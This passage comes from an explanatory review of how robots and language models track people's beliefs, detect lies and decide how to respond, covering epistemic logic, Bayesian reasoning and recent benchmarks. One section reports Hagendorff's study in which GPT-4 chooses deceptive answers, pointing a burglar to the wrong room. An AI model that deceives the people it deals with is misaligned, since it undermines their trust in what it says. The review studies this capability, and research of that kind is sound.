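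Sagara and colleagues tested the system on the Sally-Anne task with three arrangements of the room. An observer inside the game had to predict which box Sally would open, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o generated Sally's action from the simulated belief. When Sally stood behind a wall while Anne moved the diamond, the system predicted that she would open the old box. When Sally could watch the move and the observer could see her, it predicted the new box. In the third arrangement, Sally could watch but the observer couldn't see where she had gone, and the system wrongly predicted the old box.

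That third prediction follows from the rule as Sagara and colleagues implemented it, because the rule treats an unseen witness as absent. A robot that hadn't noticed Anna at the window would make the same mistake and think Ben's lie had worked. It would do better to record that it doesn't know what she saw.

Sagara and colleagues' second-order result is puzzling. They staged the ice-cream van story, in which the van moves from location A to location B and John doesn't know that Mary has heard about the move, so he should expect her to go to A. They report that Mary went to B in the simulator for John's view of her, and they count this as correct. This may be an error in the write-up, but the result as reported doesn't show that the system passed.

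Minecraft also makes the hardest part easy, since the program records where everyone is and which way they are facing. A physical robot has to estimate this, and even a perfect estimate of someone's line of sight may not be enough. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (2023) describes a rescue robot working with a doctor who is too absorbed in treating a victim to notice a fire. A robot that relied only on line of sight would assume she knew about the fire and wouldn't warn her.

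### One diagram for everybody

Dynamic epistemic logic represents everyone's beliefs in a single diagram of possible worlds instead of in separate stores. Each world describes all the facts that matter, and arrows labelled with agents' names connect the worlds. An arrow for Ben from X to Y means that if X is the real world, Ben considers Y possible. Ben believes a statement if it is true in every world that his arrows from the real world lead to.

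Once Ben has moved the key, three worlds are enough to describe the situation. X is the real one.

| World | Where the key is | Can Anna see Ben? | Anna's arrow leads to | Ben's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | box | yes | X | Y |
| Y | box | no | Z | Y |
| Z | drawer | no | Z | Z |

We find what Ben believes Anna believes by starting at X, following Ben's arrow to Y, and then following Anna's arrow from Y to Z, where the key is in the drawer. We find what Anna believes Ben believes by starting at X again and following her arrow, which stays at X, and then his, which leads to Y, where the key is in the box. Both answers match the earlier table. We can also follow Anna's arrow, then Ben's, then Anna's again, which takes us from X to X to Y to Z. So Anna believes that Ben believes that she believes the key is in the drawer. This is the third-order belief behind her test, and the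 robot gets it without building another model.

Whenever somebody acts, an update to the diagram makes two copies of every world, one in which the action has happened and one in which nothing has. From the changed copies, the arrows of agents who saw the action lead to other changed copies, while everyone else's lead to unchanged ones. Anna's arrow from Y goes to Z because in Y, where Ben thinks he is, she can't see him move the key.

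*Seeing is Believing* (Bolander, 2018) treats "Anna sees Ben" as a fact that can differ from one possible world to another, like an object's location. In an earlier version of the method, each action specified who would notice it. Bolander showed that this fails if Sally stays in the room while Anne moves the marble, because the action "Anne moves the marble unseen by Sally" still gives Sally a false belief.

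His version also needs only two events per action, however many agents there are, whereas the standard version needs 2^(n−1)+1 for n agents, or 17 for five. The number of worlds can still double with every action, so ten actions could turn one world into 1,024. In practice, a program can delete any world that can't be reached from the real one by following arrows. In a test by Dissing and Bolander, only four worlds remained after ten actions. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* also merges states that represent the same beliefs.

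Planning is harder than tracking because the robot has to search through many possible sequences of actions and work out what everyone would believe after each. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) uses the logic to plan for tasks in which a person leaves and comes back with an outdated belief. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) cites Guillaume Aucher and Bolander's 2013 paper on the undecidability of epistemic planning, which means that no program can determine for every such problem whether a plan exists. Designers therefore have to restrict the problems the robot considers.

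Ben's lie is harder to model in this logic than the window. In the standard form, an announcement has to be true, so "the key is in the drawer" isn't a possible event once the key is in the box. A true announcement can also leave Anna with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose she had walked past the window and believed that the key was in the drawer. All her arrows would lead to worlds where it is there, and if Ben confessed, she would have to discard all of them.

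A richer version of the logic orders the worlds by how plausible each agent finds them. Anna would find the drawer most plausible but still consider the box possible, and she would switch to the box after Ben's confession. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) uses models of this kind for robots whose human partners may have false beliefs. These models store in advance what each agent would believe on learning something new. In the key example, the robot would also need to specify how much each person's word counts, using the reliability scores discussed earlier.

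### Inferring beliefs from what people do

Both methods described so far need the robot to know who saw what. If Anna passed the window but the robot couldn't tell whether she looked in, it could assign a probability to each possibility and revise the probabilities based on what she does next.

One way to do this is inverse planning. A planner takes someone's beliefs and goals and predicts what she will do. Inverse planning works backwards from what she does to what she probably believes or wants. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.3 to Anna having looked in. When she comes back for her key, it expects her to go to the box with probability 0.9 if she saw Ben move it, and 0.1 if she didn't. If she goes to the box, Bayes' rule gives

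0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

The robot is now fairly confident that Anna was watching, so it can correct errors in its record of who saw what. But this inference depends on the quality of the planner. If Anna went to the box to get a pen, her action isn't evidence of what she saw, and the robot will misinterpret it unless it also considered that goal.

The planner can contain a model of another planner. Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018), in *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, simulated a chaser looking for a runner on a map of Bremen, Germany. Before each move, the chaser samples K paths it might take. For each of these, it imagines L paths the runner might take. Each imagined runner tries to stay out of sight of a chaser that it imagines heading for a random destination.

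Each of the runner's possible paths gets the weight exp(−αT), where T is the time he would spend in view, so he prefers to stay hidden. The chaser's paths get the weight exp(αT), so the chaser prefers to see him. The constant α sets how strong both preferences are. The chaser then picks its next step with probability proportional to these weights. It therefore looks where a runner would hide from a simpler chaser than itself.

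This takes K × L imagined runners for every move. If K and L are both 100, that is 10,000, and another level with 100 samples each would make it a million. Seaman and colleagues end the recursion by giving the innermost chaser no beliefs about the runner. They also assume that the runner always knows where the chaser is, perhaps from a police radio. They describe this as the worst case for the chaser, but if the runner doesn't know where the chaser is, a chaser that assumes he does would expect evasive moves he has no reason to make.

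Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs*, used probabilities for perception. They consider logic-based systems brittle because these depend on hand-designed variables and structures and cope badly with noise and errors. Their system combines several camera views and looks for the most probable account of where every person and object is. They filmed eight scenes with four cameras each, in which three people moved 12 to 16 cups, many of them alike. In one scene, a man leaves a red cup in a room, a second person adds another red cup, and a third moves the man's cup to the next room. The system keeps track of which cup is which and infers that the man thinks his cup is still where he left it.

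This system uses a crude belief rule, which assumes that a person remembers the objects as they were when the camera last saw that person in the area. It therefore assigns the same beliefs to someone who had her back to the table as to someone who was watching it. It also tracks only first-order beliefs.

The three approaches compare as follows.

| Approach | What the robot stores | What an event does | What drives the cost | Weak link |
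|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested stores and simulators | A separate scene for each nested view | Changes a view only if the agent there could see the event | (n−1)^k views at depth k | Knowing what each person saw and noticed |
| Dynamic epistemic logic | Possible worlds, with arrows for each agent | Copies the worlds and redirects the arrows of those who missed the event | Worlds can double with each event | Lies, and recovering from false beliefs |
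| Probabilistic models | Probabilities for people's beliefs and plans | Raises the probability of whatever best predicts it | Samples multiply with each nested planner | Whether people act as the planner predicts |

A robot could use the visibility rule from moment to moment and switch to inverse planning when someone does something that the beliefs it has recorded for them don't explain.

### Tests on a physical robot

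Research on robots with theory of mind began with more basic skills. Around 2000, Brian Scassellati at MIT was trying to make a humanoid robot find faces and eyes, which it must do before it can judge what anybody sees. Breazeal's robot later achieved first-order belief tracking. Software progressed faster than robots did, and Bolander lists a program from 2000, CRIBB, that handled second-order tasks.

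Dissing and Bolander believed their robot was the first to pass a higher-order false-belief task. They used Pepper, a humanoid robot, with two cameras on tripods beside it. The robot watched people move colored cubes between boxes, and each cube and box carried a printed marker for easy recognition. If a person's hand reached a cube and the cube then disappeared into a box, the program recorded that the person had put it there. The program updated its diagram of possible worlds after each action, and people could ask the robot aloud where someone believed a cube was.

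Fifty people who had never worked with the robot acted out the Sally-Anne task in pairs. In all 25 runs, the robot gave the right answer about the false belief. But in most runs it missed at least one action, usually because someone had moved a cube too fast for the cameras to read its marker. The experimenters then asked the participant to repeat the action. The perfect score therefore shows that the reasoning worked once the robot had perceived every action, which it would not have done in most runs without the experimenters' help.

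The second-order test had three people and one cube, which started in box 1. A left the room. B moved the cube to box 2 and left. C moved it back to box 1. Then A returned, moved it to box 2 and left again. A and B now both correctly believed the cube was in box 2, but each thought the other believed it was in box 1. When asked where A believed that B believed the cube was, the robot correctly answered "in box 1". Dissing and Bolander had worked out the story on paper and then performed it in front of the robot, without programming the robot specially for it. They don't report how many times they ran the test.

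They also had the robot use the beliefs it tracked to decide when to offer information. If a person said she had come for a particular cube, the robot told her where it was only if she didn't already have the right box in mind. It did the same when someone reached for a box that no longer held what that person expected. Without some record of people's beliefs, the robot couldn't avoid telling them what they already know.

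However, this robot would fail in the case of the key. It assumed that everyone notices when somebody enters or leaves, and that people in the same place can all see each other, so it had no way to represent a secret watcher. Its update rule was also simpler than Bolander's, because it checked who could see whom only in the real world instead of in each possible world. Anna really can see Ben, so under this rule the robot would wrongly conclude that Ben thinks she saw him, and it would miss the one belief that explains his lie. It also couldn't have processed the lie itself, because it had no way to represent announcements.

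The robot also assumed that its own beliefs were true, so if someone moved a cube outside the cameras' view, it had no way to correct its false belief. Dissing and Bolander cite this limitation and announcements as reasons to move to the richer logic.

### Simulated households in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests use language models that control simulated bodies. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 590 scenes in virtual homes, and 390 of them are about correcting a false belief. In a typical scene, Alice leaves an apple on the table, David puts it in the refrigerator, and Alice comes back and looks around. A model is given the video and has to describe what Alice believes, decide how to help, and list the actions a robot should take. Zhang and colleagues call this second-order reasoning because they count the robot's own belief, but the task only requires attributing a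 first-order belief to Alice.

Zhang and colleagues scored each action list by how many of the expected steps it contained. GPT-4o scored 2.9%, a smaller model they trained on the task scored 15.4%, and nine people who watched the same videos scored 26.3%. Since the people presumably understood that Alice was looking for her apple, their low score suggests that many sensible answers don't match the expected steps. For example, telling Alice where the apple is doesn't match an answer that involves fetching it.

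A correct action is also weak evidence of belief tracking here. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misread the start of a scene and still help if it knows where the object ended up. A robot that brings people what they seem to be looking for needs to know what Alice wants and where the apple is, but not where she thinks it is. Some scenes are harder to solve this way because the camera loses sight of the object. In those scenes, the robot is expected to tell the returning person that the object has moved.

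The models had the most difficulty inferring people's beliefs from video. They tended to describe the room instead of what people did in it. From a kitchen scene, they inferred that someone wanted to clean up when she was searching for something. Several open models did much better on scenes with dialogue, where people's words revealed what they believed or wanted.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can act on what they know about each other. Each of its 300 tasks puts two or more agents, usually three, in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which table a bowl belongs on, while only another can reach that table. A task is solved when every object is in the right place or state. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could finish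 when they all had the same information, so that failures would be unlikely to come from clumsy navigation.

Juneja and colleagues ran seven models three times on each task. On the harder half of the benchmark, no model solved any task all three times, and success on a single run ranged from 3.3% to 8.3%. On direct questions, such as what another agent thinks the state of the fridge is, the same models averaged 45.0% correct. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the models can report their partners' beliefs but can't reliably use them.

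On the easier half, Gemini-Flash succeeded on 42.5% of runs but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly, and Gemini-Pro also did better at the tasks than at the questions. We wouldn't expect this if reporting a belief were simply easier than acting on it. Juneja and colleagues also generated the harder tasks largely from examples that a group of three models had failed. Two of those three, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2, were among the seven they tested, so the low scores on those tasks are partly a result of how they built the test. The percentages they report are consistent with 40 tasks in each half rather than the full 150, which leaves more room for chance.

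They examined 40 individual failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, the only agent that knew the right table first wrote to a partner it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the one it could. In eight cases, an agent did its part of the job but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know had been told. The models had the necessary facts but didn't work out in time who lacked them.

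Half of the tasks give agents private goals alongside the shared one. Some agents announced their private goal at once, which let their partners block it. Ben has to avoid this mistake when he lies to Anna, by keeping track of what she doesn't know and not telling her. But Juneja and colleagues left fully adversarial settings for later work, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well an agent would cope with a partner like Ben.

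## How should a robot move from a contradiction to a verdict and a response?

When someone contradicts a robot's beliefs, the robot learns that one of them is wrong, but not why. In an example from Bridewell and Isaac, a doctor asks a patient whether he is allergic to ibuprofen, and he says yes because he doesn't know what it is and is embarrassed to ask. A second patient might say yes because he misremembers a reaction to another drug, and a third because he hopes to get something stronger. If none of them is allergic, all three have given the same false answer, the first from ignorance, the second from error and the third from deceit. The doctor should explain what ibuprofen is to the first patient, correct the second, and be careful about what she prescribes to the third.

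Reasoning from the answer to its cause is abduction, inferring the hypothesis that best explains an observation. Deduction would not be enough, because even if every drug seeker invented an allergy, a patient who invented one might not be a drug seeker. An abductive conclusion can be wrong even when all the observations behind it are correct, so the robot must be able to withdraw it.

Bridewell and Isaac argue that a statement's falsity is only a starting point, and that the hearer has to combine it with other evidence about the speaker. When Alistair praised Will's singing, for example, that evidence was Alistair's good taste in music. If Alistair had liked every bad singer he ever heard, Will could have concluded that he meant the praise.

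For their own framework, Bridewell and Isaac proposed using AbRA, an abductive program described in *A Computational Account of Everyday Abductive Inference* (Bridewell and Langley, 2011). Deductive programs tend to break down when their beliefs are inconsistent, and Bridewell and Isaac expected AbRA to cope better.

### Two questions and six steps

Isaac and Bridewell reduce the problem to two questions, whether the speaker has an ulterior motive and what he believes about the disputed statement. Answering one makes it easier to answer the other. If Jones already knows that Pratt wants to stir up trouble at the office, he only has to find out whether Pratt has any evidence of favouritism. If he knows that Pratt was away last month and can't know why Smith was promoted, he only has to find out whether Pratt is fishing for information or bullshitting.

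FIDE's recipe for answering these questions has six steps:

1. Set aside the kinds of ignorance and deception that the situation makes unlikely.
2. Decide how much detail the next action requires.
3. Check whether the beliefs and goals recorded so far fit a special rule, such as one for pandering.
4. Ask whether the speaker has an ulterior motive.
5. Ask what he believes about the disputed statement.
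6. If the result is still too vague to choose an action, assume a motive or a belief, whichever is missing, and go back to step 3.

The first step can save a lot of work. Isaac and Bridewell think a hearer can often ignore misspeaking, ignorance and paltering. If Jones does so, he can conclude that Pratt is mistaken if Pratt believes what he said, and has some other motive if he doesn't. With witness testimony, Jones could ignore bullshit too. But a car buyer who ignores paltering will be unprepared for a salesman who praises the good wheels.

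The second step keeps the robot from speculating unnecessarily. If Pratt is Jones's equal, Jones can ignore the remark once he suspects a motive. If Pratt is his boss, Jones can still ignore bullshit, but a lie may be a hint that Pratt expects more flattery, or that he wants Jones to keep quiet when the promotion comes up at a meeting.

Isaac and Bridewell apply the same advice to the patient who wants Vicodin. They say that an emergency physician needs to know only whether he is lying, so that she can treat him or turn him away. A general practitioner may also need to know why, because she should send a drug dealer away but recommend a treatment programme to an addict. In the emergency room case, they overlook that a drug seeker may still be in severe pain, so his lie about the allergy justifies refusing him Vicodin but not leaving him untreated.

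The third and sixth steps also need more work. The rule suggested for pandering in the third step is to infer an ulterior motive whenever Jones thinks that Pratt believes Jones wants him to hold a certain opinion. But Pratt may know what Jones wants to hear and sincerely agree with it. In the sixth step, the robot assumes whatever is missing, but the recipe doesn't include a way to compare that assumption with the alternatives or a rule for when to give up.

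Isaac and Bridewell acknowledge that the recipe is "far from a well defined computational procedure", and they left specific inference rules out of their paper. Nobody appears to have published an implementation. Researchers have built a related abductive program that interprets fables in which characters make mistakes or deceive each other, but a fable is much shorter and tidier than a conversation with a patient.

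### Advil and Motrin

Bridewell and Isaac's variant of the Vicodin dialogue changes only the names of the drugs. The patient says that he is allergic to Advil but that Motrin helped last time. Both are brands of ibuprofen, so he contradicts himself just as the first patient did.

They test for a possible ulterior motive by checking whether several unrelated goals could explain what the speaker says. Motrin, unlike Vicodin, would only relieve the patient's pain, so the physician finds no ulterior motive and can infer that the patient confused the names or misremembered a reaction. The table applies FIDE's recipe to both dialogues.

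| Step | "Allergic to Tylenol, Vicodin helped" | "Allergic to Advil, Motrin helped" |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside unlikely categories | A lie and a false belief remain | A lie and a false belief remain |
| Decide how much detail is needed | Enough to choose a painkiller | Enough to choose a painkiller |
| Look for a special pattern | None | None |
| Look for an ulterior motive | Intoxication, or selling the drug | None found |
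| Infer what he believes | Perhaps that he has no allergy | Probably that Advil and Motrin are different drugs |
| Choose the next action | Offer ibuprofen and ask about the allergy | Explain that they are the same drug and ask about the allergy |

Motrin may still be unsafe for the second patient even if the physician decides he is honest. He may be right about the allergy and wrong about which drug helped, so she should take the allergy more seriously once she has ruled out a lie.

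The test can find only motives the machine knows about. Suppose the man who asked for Motrin has no headache and wants a note excusing him from work. His mistake about the drugs may be genuine, but he is still lying to the physician. A machine that considers only what drugs do would miss this. But a machine with a long list of human motives would find one behind almost any request, since a patient who asks for another blanket may be cold or may want company. The machine therefore needs some idea of how common each motive is.

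### How much does one contradiction prove?

A robot can use Bayes' rule to weigh the contradiction against how common lying is. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of patients who ask for Vicodin are lying, and that 40% of the lying patients contradict themselves in this way, compared with 2% of the honest ones. Of 1,000 patients who ask, 20 of the 50 who are lying and 19 of the 950 who are honest would contradict themselves. A patient who contradicts himself is therefore lying with probability 20/39, or about 51%.

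Now suppose that only 0.5% of patients who ask for Motrin are lying, because they have little to gain. Of 10,000 such patients, 20 liars and 199 honest people contradict themselves, so the probability that a contradiction comes from a liar is 20/219, or 9%. The contradiction is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the weaker motive changes the verdict from an even chance of lying to probable honesty.

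Suppose the physician then finds a record that the man who wants Vicodin once took acetaminophen without a reaction. If 80% of the lying patients who contradict themselves have such a record, compared with 30% of the honest ones, the probability that he is lying rises from 51% to 74%.

The 30% may be too low. Most honest patients who contradict themselves in this way are confused about their drugs, and many of them will have taken acetaminophen without harm. Bridewell and Isaac mention such a record as a reason to think a patient is confused. If 70% of these honest patients had one, the probability of a lie would rise only to 55%. The record is good evidence that the patient isn't allergic, but it may be poor evidence that he knows he isn't.

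A second contradiction has the same problem. It would raise the probability from 51% to 95% if it were independent of the first and equally strong evidence. But a patient who has already confused two drugs is more likely than most to confuse two more, so the real increase would be smaller.

A robot will rarely know the right starting figure for how likely a speaker is to lie. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes truth-default theory, which holds that people generally assume honesty because lies are rare and a few prolific liars tell most of them. People become suspicious when prompted by something like a hidden goal, an inconsistency or a warning from someone else. The adaptive physician behaves in much the same way. If a few people do most of the lying, an average rate will be too high for most speakers and much too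 low for those few.

### Choosing what to do

Whether 51% is high enough depends on what the robot is about to do. Let p be the probability that the speaker is lying, F the cost of taking some action against an honest speaker, and M the cost of failing to take it against a liar. The action has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (F + M).

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed lie, the robot should accuse someone only when the probability that they are lying is above 90%. If failing to check a liar's story is nine times as bad as checking an honest person's, the robot should check whenever that probability is above 10%. Between 10% and 90%, a range that includes both the 51% and the 74%, it should therefore check the story without accusing the person.

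Bridewell and Isaac suggest that a robot may need to challenge someone who lies and educate someone who holds a false belief. They also suggest that clarification should resolve a disagreement when there is no ulterior motive.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supply evidence | The speaker is probably mistaken | Tell the patient that Advil and Motrin are both ibuprofen |
| Ask a question | Two explanations remain, and they predict different answers | Ask whether the patient would take ibuprofen instead of Vicodin |
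| Verify independently | A source outside the speaker's control can settle the matter | Check the allergy against hospital records |
| Decline to act | Acting on a false statement could do harm that is hard to undo | Withhold a second dose until a nurse has checked |
| Challenge | Strong evidence makes a mistake unlikely, and the robot needs an explanation | Ask a visitor why he gave two different names |
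| Alert a person | The stakes are high, or the robot lacks the authority to decide | Tell the nurse that a resident and the dispenser disagree |
| Let it pass | Nothing the robot will do depends on the statement | Say nothing when a resident exaggerates an old dancing career |

A good question is one that an honest speaker and a liar would answer differently. "Are you sure you're allergic?" is a bad one, because both will say yes. Offering ibuprofen is better. Suppose 90% of honest patients would accept it, compared with 20% of those lying to get a narcotic. If the patient accepts, the probability that he is lying falls from 51% to 19%. If he refuses, it rises only to 89%, because some honest patients can't take ibuprofen. Ibuprofen also treats the headache, so the physician loses little by offering it to an honest patient.

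Robots can use actions in the same way when they are unsure what somebody meant. The program in Janíček's *Abductive Reasoning for Continual Dialogue Understanding* (2011) tries to infer a speaker's intention. It builds partial explanations of what the person says to a robot, identifies what information would confirm them, and carries out test actions to get it. A robot that suspected a lie could test its competing explanations similarly.

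The order of questions and evidence matters too. If the physician first explains that Vicodin contains the same ingredient as Tylenol, a liar can claim that the allergy was to a dye in the tablets. She should ask what happened when he took Tylenol before she shows him the contradiction. This doesn't harm an honest patient, who still gets the chance to realise that he mixed up the names. Loconte and colleagues list the strategic use of evidence among the interviewing methods that improve people's lie detection. In this method, an interviewer withholds what she knows until the other person has committed to an account.

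Isaac and Bridewell mention that a hearer might sometimes decide to take part in a falsehood, which goes further than letting it pass. A robot that says nothing about the resident's dancing career has misled nobody, but it is lying too if it tells her visitors that it has seen the photographs.

### A care home and a locked door

Suppose a resident of a care home tells a robot that she hasn't had her painkiller, but the dispenser recorded a dose an hour ago. She may have forgotten, she may have dropped the tablet, or she may want more than her doctor prescribed. Whichever is true, the robot should not give her another dose until someone has checked, so it doesn't need to decide whether she is lying. It can tell her what the dispenser recorded, ask whether she is in pain, and call a nurse.

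An accusation would be especially likely to be wrong here. If many of the residents have poor memories, honest people might contradict the records in 20% of conversations instead of 2%. With the other illustrative figures unchanged, the probability that a contradiction indicates a lie would fall from 51% to 10%. A false accusation could also hurt a frightened or confused person who depends on the robot every day, and she might stop telling it when she is in pain.

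Being fooled can still be dangerous, because an extra dose could poison her, but wrongly believing that she has had her tablet would leave her in pain. The robot can protect her from both mistakes by treating the dose as unconfirmed and having it checked promptly, which a verdict on her honesty would not do.

A security robot deals with people who have more reason to lie. Suppose a man arrives at an office building at night and says he has come to repair the lift, but no repair is scheduled. The robot can keep the door closed and ring the lift company, using the number in the building's records rather than one he provides. The call delays an honest repairman by only a few minutes, whereas the tenants may lose a great deal if the robot lets in a thief. But if the robot accuses the man or calls the police, a clerical error could do an honest repairman serious harm.

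False accusations become even more common when many people are checked for a rare kind of lie. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), a critique of the border lie-detection project iBorderCtrl, cites a 2003 review by the US National Research Council. The review concluded that even if the polygraph worked as its vendors claimed, it would produce too many false positives to be useful for screening populations in which the events it is meant to find are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 travellers are lying about something serious, and that a machine flags 80% of the liars and 10% of everyone else. It will flag 80 liars and 9,990 honest travellers, so more than 99% of the people it flags will be honest. The guard robot at the locked door has an easier task because it investigates one man over a specific discrepancy.

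A robot may also face someone whose plan it can't work out. Alon, Barnby and colleagues built agents for facing opponents who reason at a deeper level than the agents can represent. Their framework adds a detector for behaviour that doesn't fit the agent's expectations, and a separate policy for the agent to follow when this happens. The agents could thus recognise that an opponent was deceiving them without understanding how, and deter the opponent with a credible threat. The framework reduced exploitation by more sophisticated opponents in two kinds of game, one partly cooperative and one purely competitive. The guard robot could use such a detector and keep the door shut when a visitor's behaviour makes no sense. Threats are a poor way to deal with patients, whose behaviour may seem anomalous because they are ill.

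### How people respond to a suspicious machine

Experiments in which a robot accuses people of lying are hard to find, but there is some evidence about blame. In *I think you are doing a bad job!* (van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, 2021), 60 people each played a counting game with the humanoid robot Pepper. The game always placed the team sixth. Pepper then blamed either itself or its partner for doing a bad job, and the displayed scores made the blame look either correct or incorrect. People rated the robot more positively when it blamed itself, and this seemed especially true when that blame was incorrect.

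The result suggests that a robot should express doubt by admitting that it may be wrong, although there were only about 15 people in each condition and failing at a game is much less serious than lying. The robot could say, "My record shows a dose at two o'clock, but the record may be wrong." This is accurate, since a dispenser can fail, and it makes it easier for the resident to correct herself. The robot should not claim to have made a mistake when it believes it hasn't.

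People can react strongly when a robot wrongly contradicts them. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie miscounted the items students had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most of the 40 students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% held it at least somewhat morally accountable. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* raises the question of whether the robot deliberately deceived the students or had a malfunction for which a human is responsible. The students had to explain a false statement with little evidence about its cause, which is the same problem the robot has with its patients. A robot that accuses an honest person of lying may therefore be suspected of lying too.

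If the robot alerts a colleague instead, the colleague may not act on the warning. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 2,040 people each judged one written statement about somebody's weekend plans. Participants knew that half of the statements were lies and earned a bonus for judging correctly, but only 19% of those without help accused the writer of lying. In a group where everyone saw an algorithm's verdict, the accusation rate was 30% overall and 40% when the verdict was "lie".

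A third group could buy the verdict for five pence. Just under a third did, and when the verdict was "lie", 85% of them made the accusation. These people may have trusted algorithms more than the others. They were probably not much more willing to accuse in general. In another group, people who asked for the verdict but didn't get it accused only slightly more often than those who hadn't asked, and the difference was not statistically significant. A nurse who asks the robot for its opinion may therefore follow it too readily, but one who gets an alert without asking may ignore it.

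Making the alert sound more certain may not help. Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people statements about events such as car accidents and surgery, each with the verdict of a fictitious AI model. They told some participants that the model was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and varied its confidence in each verdict. They expected people to stay closer to the accurate model's verdicts when it was confident. People followed the accurate model more, but they deviated further from confident verdicts than from hesitant ones, especially when the verdict was deception. This could be partly because an extreme verdict leaves more room to disagree on a numerical scale, but that wouldn't explain why people resisted accusations more. Loconte and colleagues attribute some of the resistance to people overestimating their own ability to detect lies, and they also discuss the negative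 social consequences of accusing someone.

Human review made the model's performance worse or left it unchanged. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a machine alone judged 69% of statements correctly, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its judgments. Having a person review a robot's suspicions therefore may not correct the robot's errors.

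The robot could pass on the evidence instead of a verdict. People in these experiments had little to check beyond a stranger's statement and a machine's opinion of it. A nurse who reads "he reports an allergy to acetaminophen, but took it in March with no recorded reaction" can look at the March record and ask the patient about it without first deciding whether to trust the robot.

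## Can today's language models track their own and others' beliefs?

Many robots now use a language model, a program trained to predict text, to hold conversations and plan actions. If the care-home robot passes a resident's complaint about her painkiller to a language model, the model has to keep track of what she believes. Bridewell and Isaac would have given the robot a separate store for her beliefs. A language model has no separate store unless a programmer adds one, so any record of her beliefs must be in the model's internal activity or in text it writes before answering. Many recent models can write out their reasoning first, which makes a large difference on some tests of belief tracking.

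### High scores on short stories

Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave ten models short stories about hidden valuables. In one, a man who wants to see an expensive item asks you which room it is in. Only you know, and you point to the wrong room. The model has to predict where he will look. In a harder version, somebody has told the man that you plan to trick him. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered correctly 99% of the time on the first version and 95% on the second. Older models such as BLOOM scored close to chance.

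Hagendorff then changed the man into a burglar and asked the models which room they would point out to him. GPT-4 chose the wrong room, which protects the item, 98% of the time. In a harder version, the burglar expects a trick, so only the truth will mislead him. Reasoning step by step could help the models in complex cases like this.

Reasoning through the harder story means attributing to the man a belief about your intention, which takes at least second-order attribution. But each question had only two possible answers, so a model could pass without tracking anyone's beliefs. It could answer the simple version by naming the room you pointed to, and the harder one by switching to the other room whenever the story mentions a warning. Hagendorff relies only on the models' behaviour and makes no claims about their inner states.

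Researchers have argued about such scores ever since. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review the dispute in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Strachan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and understood irony better than people did, but the tasks came from earlier publications that were probably in its training data. Scores were lower when researchers wrote new tasks. On one new set, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people. On another set, forty stories written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis, it solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

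Tomer Ullman made small changes to familiar tasks. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. In Ullman's version the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many original tasks but failed to recognise that changes like this removed the false belief. Pi and colleagues later traced many of the errors models made on Ullman's tasks to poor knowledge of the physical world. When they spelled out that someone can see what is inside a transparent bag, many of the errors disappeared.

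Either failure would make a robot misjudge what people know, but the second may be easier to fix. The robot could state in words what each person can see, so the model would only have to work out what that person believes.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran the newest large test on fresh stories in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They gave 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 192 versions of twelve stories. In half of the versions, a character was present when somebody moved an object, and in the other half the character was away. The character's presence or absence reliably changed the predictions of only 14 models. The best model was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Larger models generally did better, but even the largest were small and old by 2026 standards, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest current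 models.

Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". A test that always uses "thinks" may therefore make models look better at tracking false beliefs than they are. *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, reports that the psychologist Geoff Bird called for abandoning inadequate tests and benchmarks.

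### Ask, tell or pass

A test can avoid some of these problems by making a model act on what people know instead of describing it. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, built such a test as a text game. The model is player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. It reads a description of people walking in and out of a room and moving objects between a bag, a box and a basket. People in the room see everything that happens there, while those outside know only who enters and leaves.

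At the end, the players are told who will have to name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team one point. Before that player answers, the model can ask another player about a container, tell another player what is in one, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point, and passing deducts nothing. Players are allowed to lie.

The game has four tasks.

| Task | Who has to answer | When the model should pass | When it should act |
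|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | The model | It was in the room until the end | It left while others stayed, so it should ask its teammate |
| Teammate's knowledge | The teammate | The teammate saw the final contents | The contents changed while the teammate was out, so it should tell |
| True or false belief | The teammate | The teammate has left but is still right | The teammate has left and is now wrong, so it should tell |
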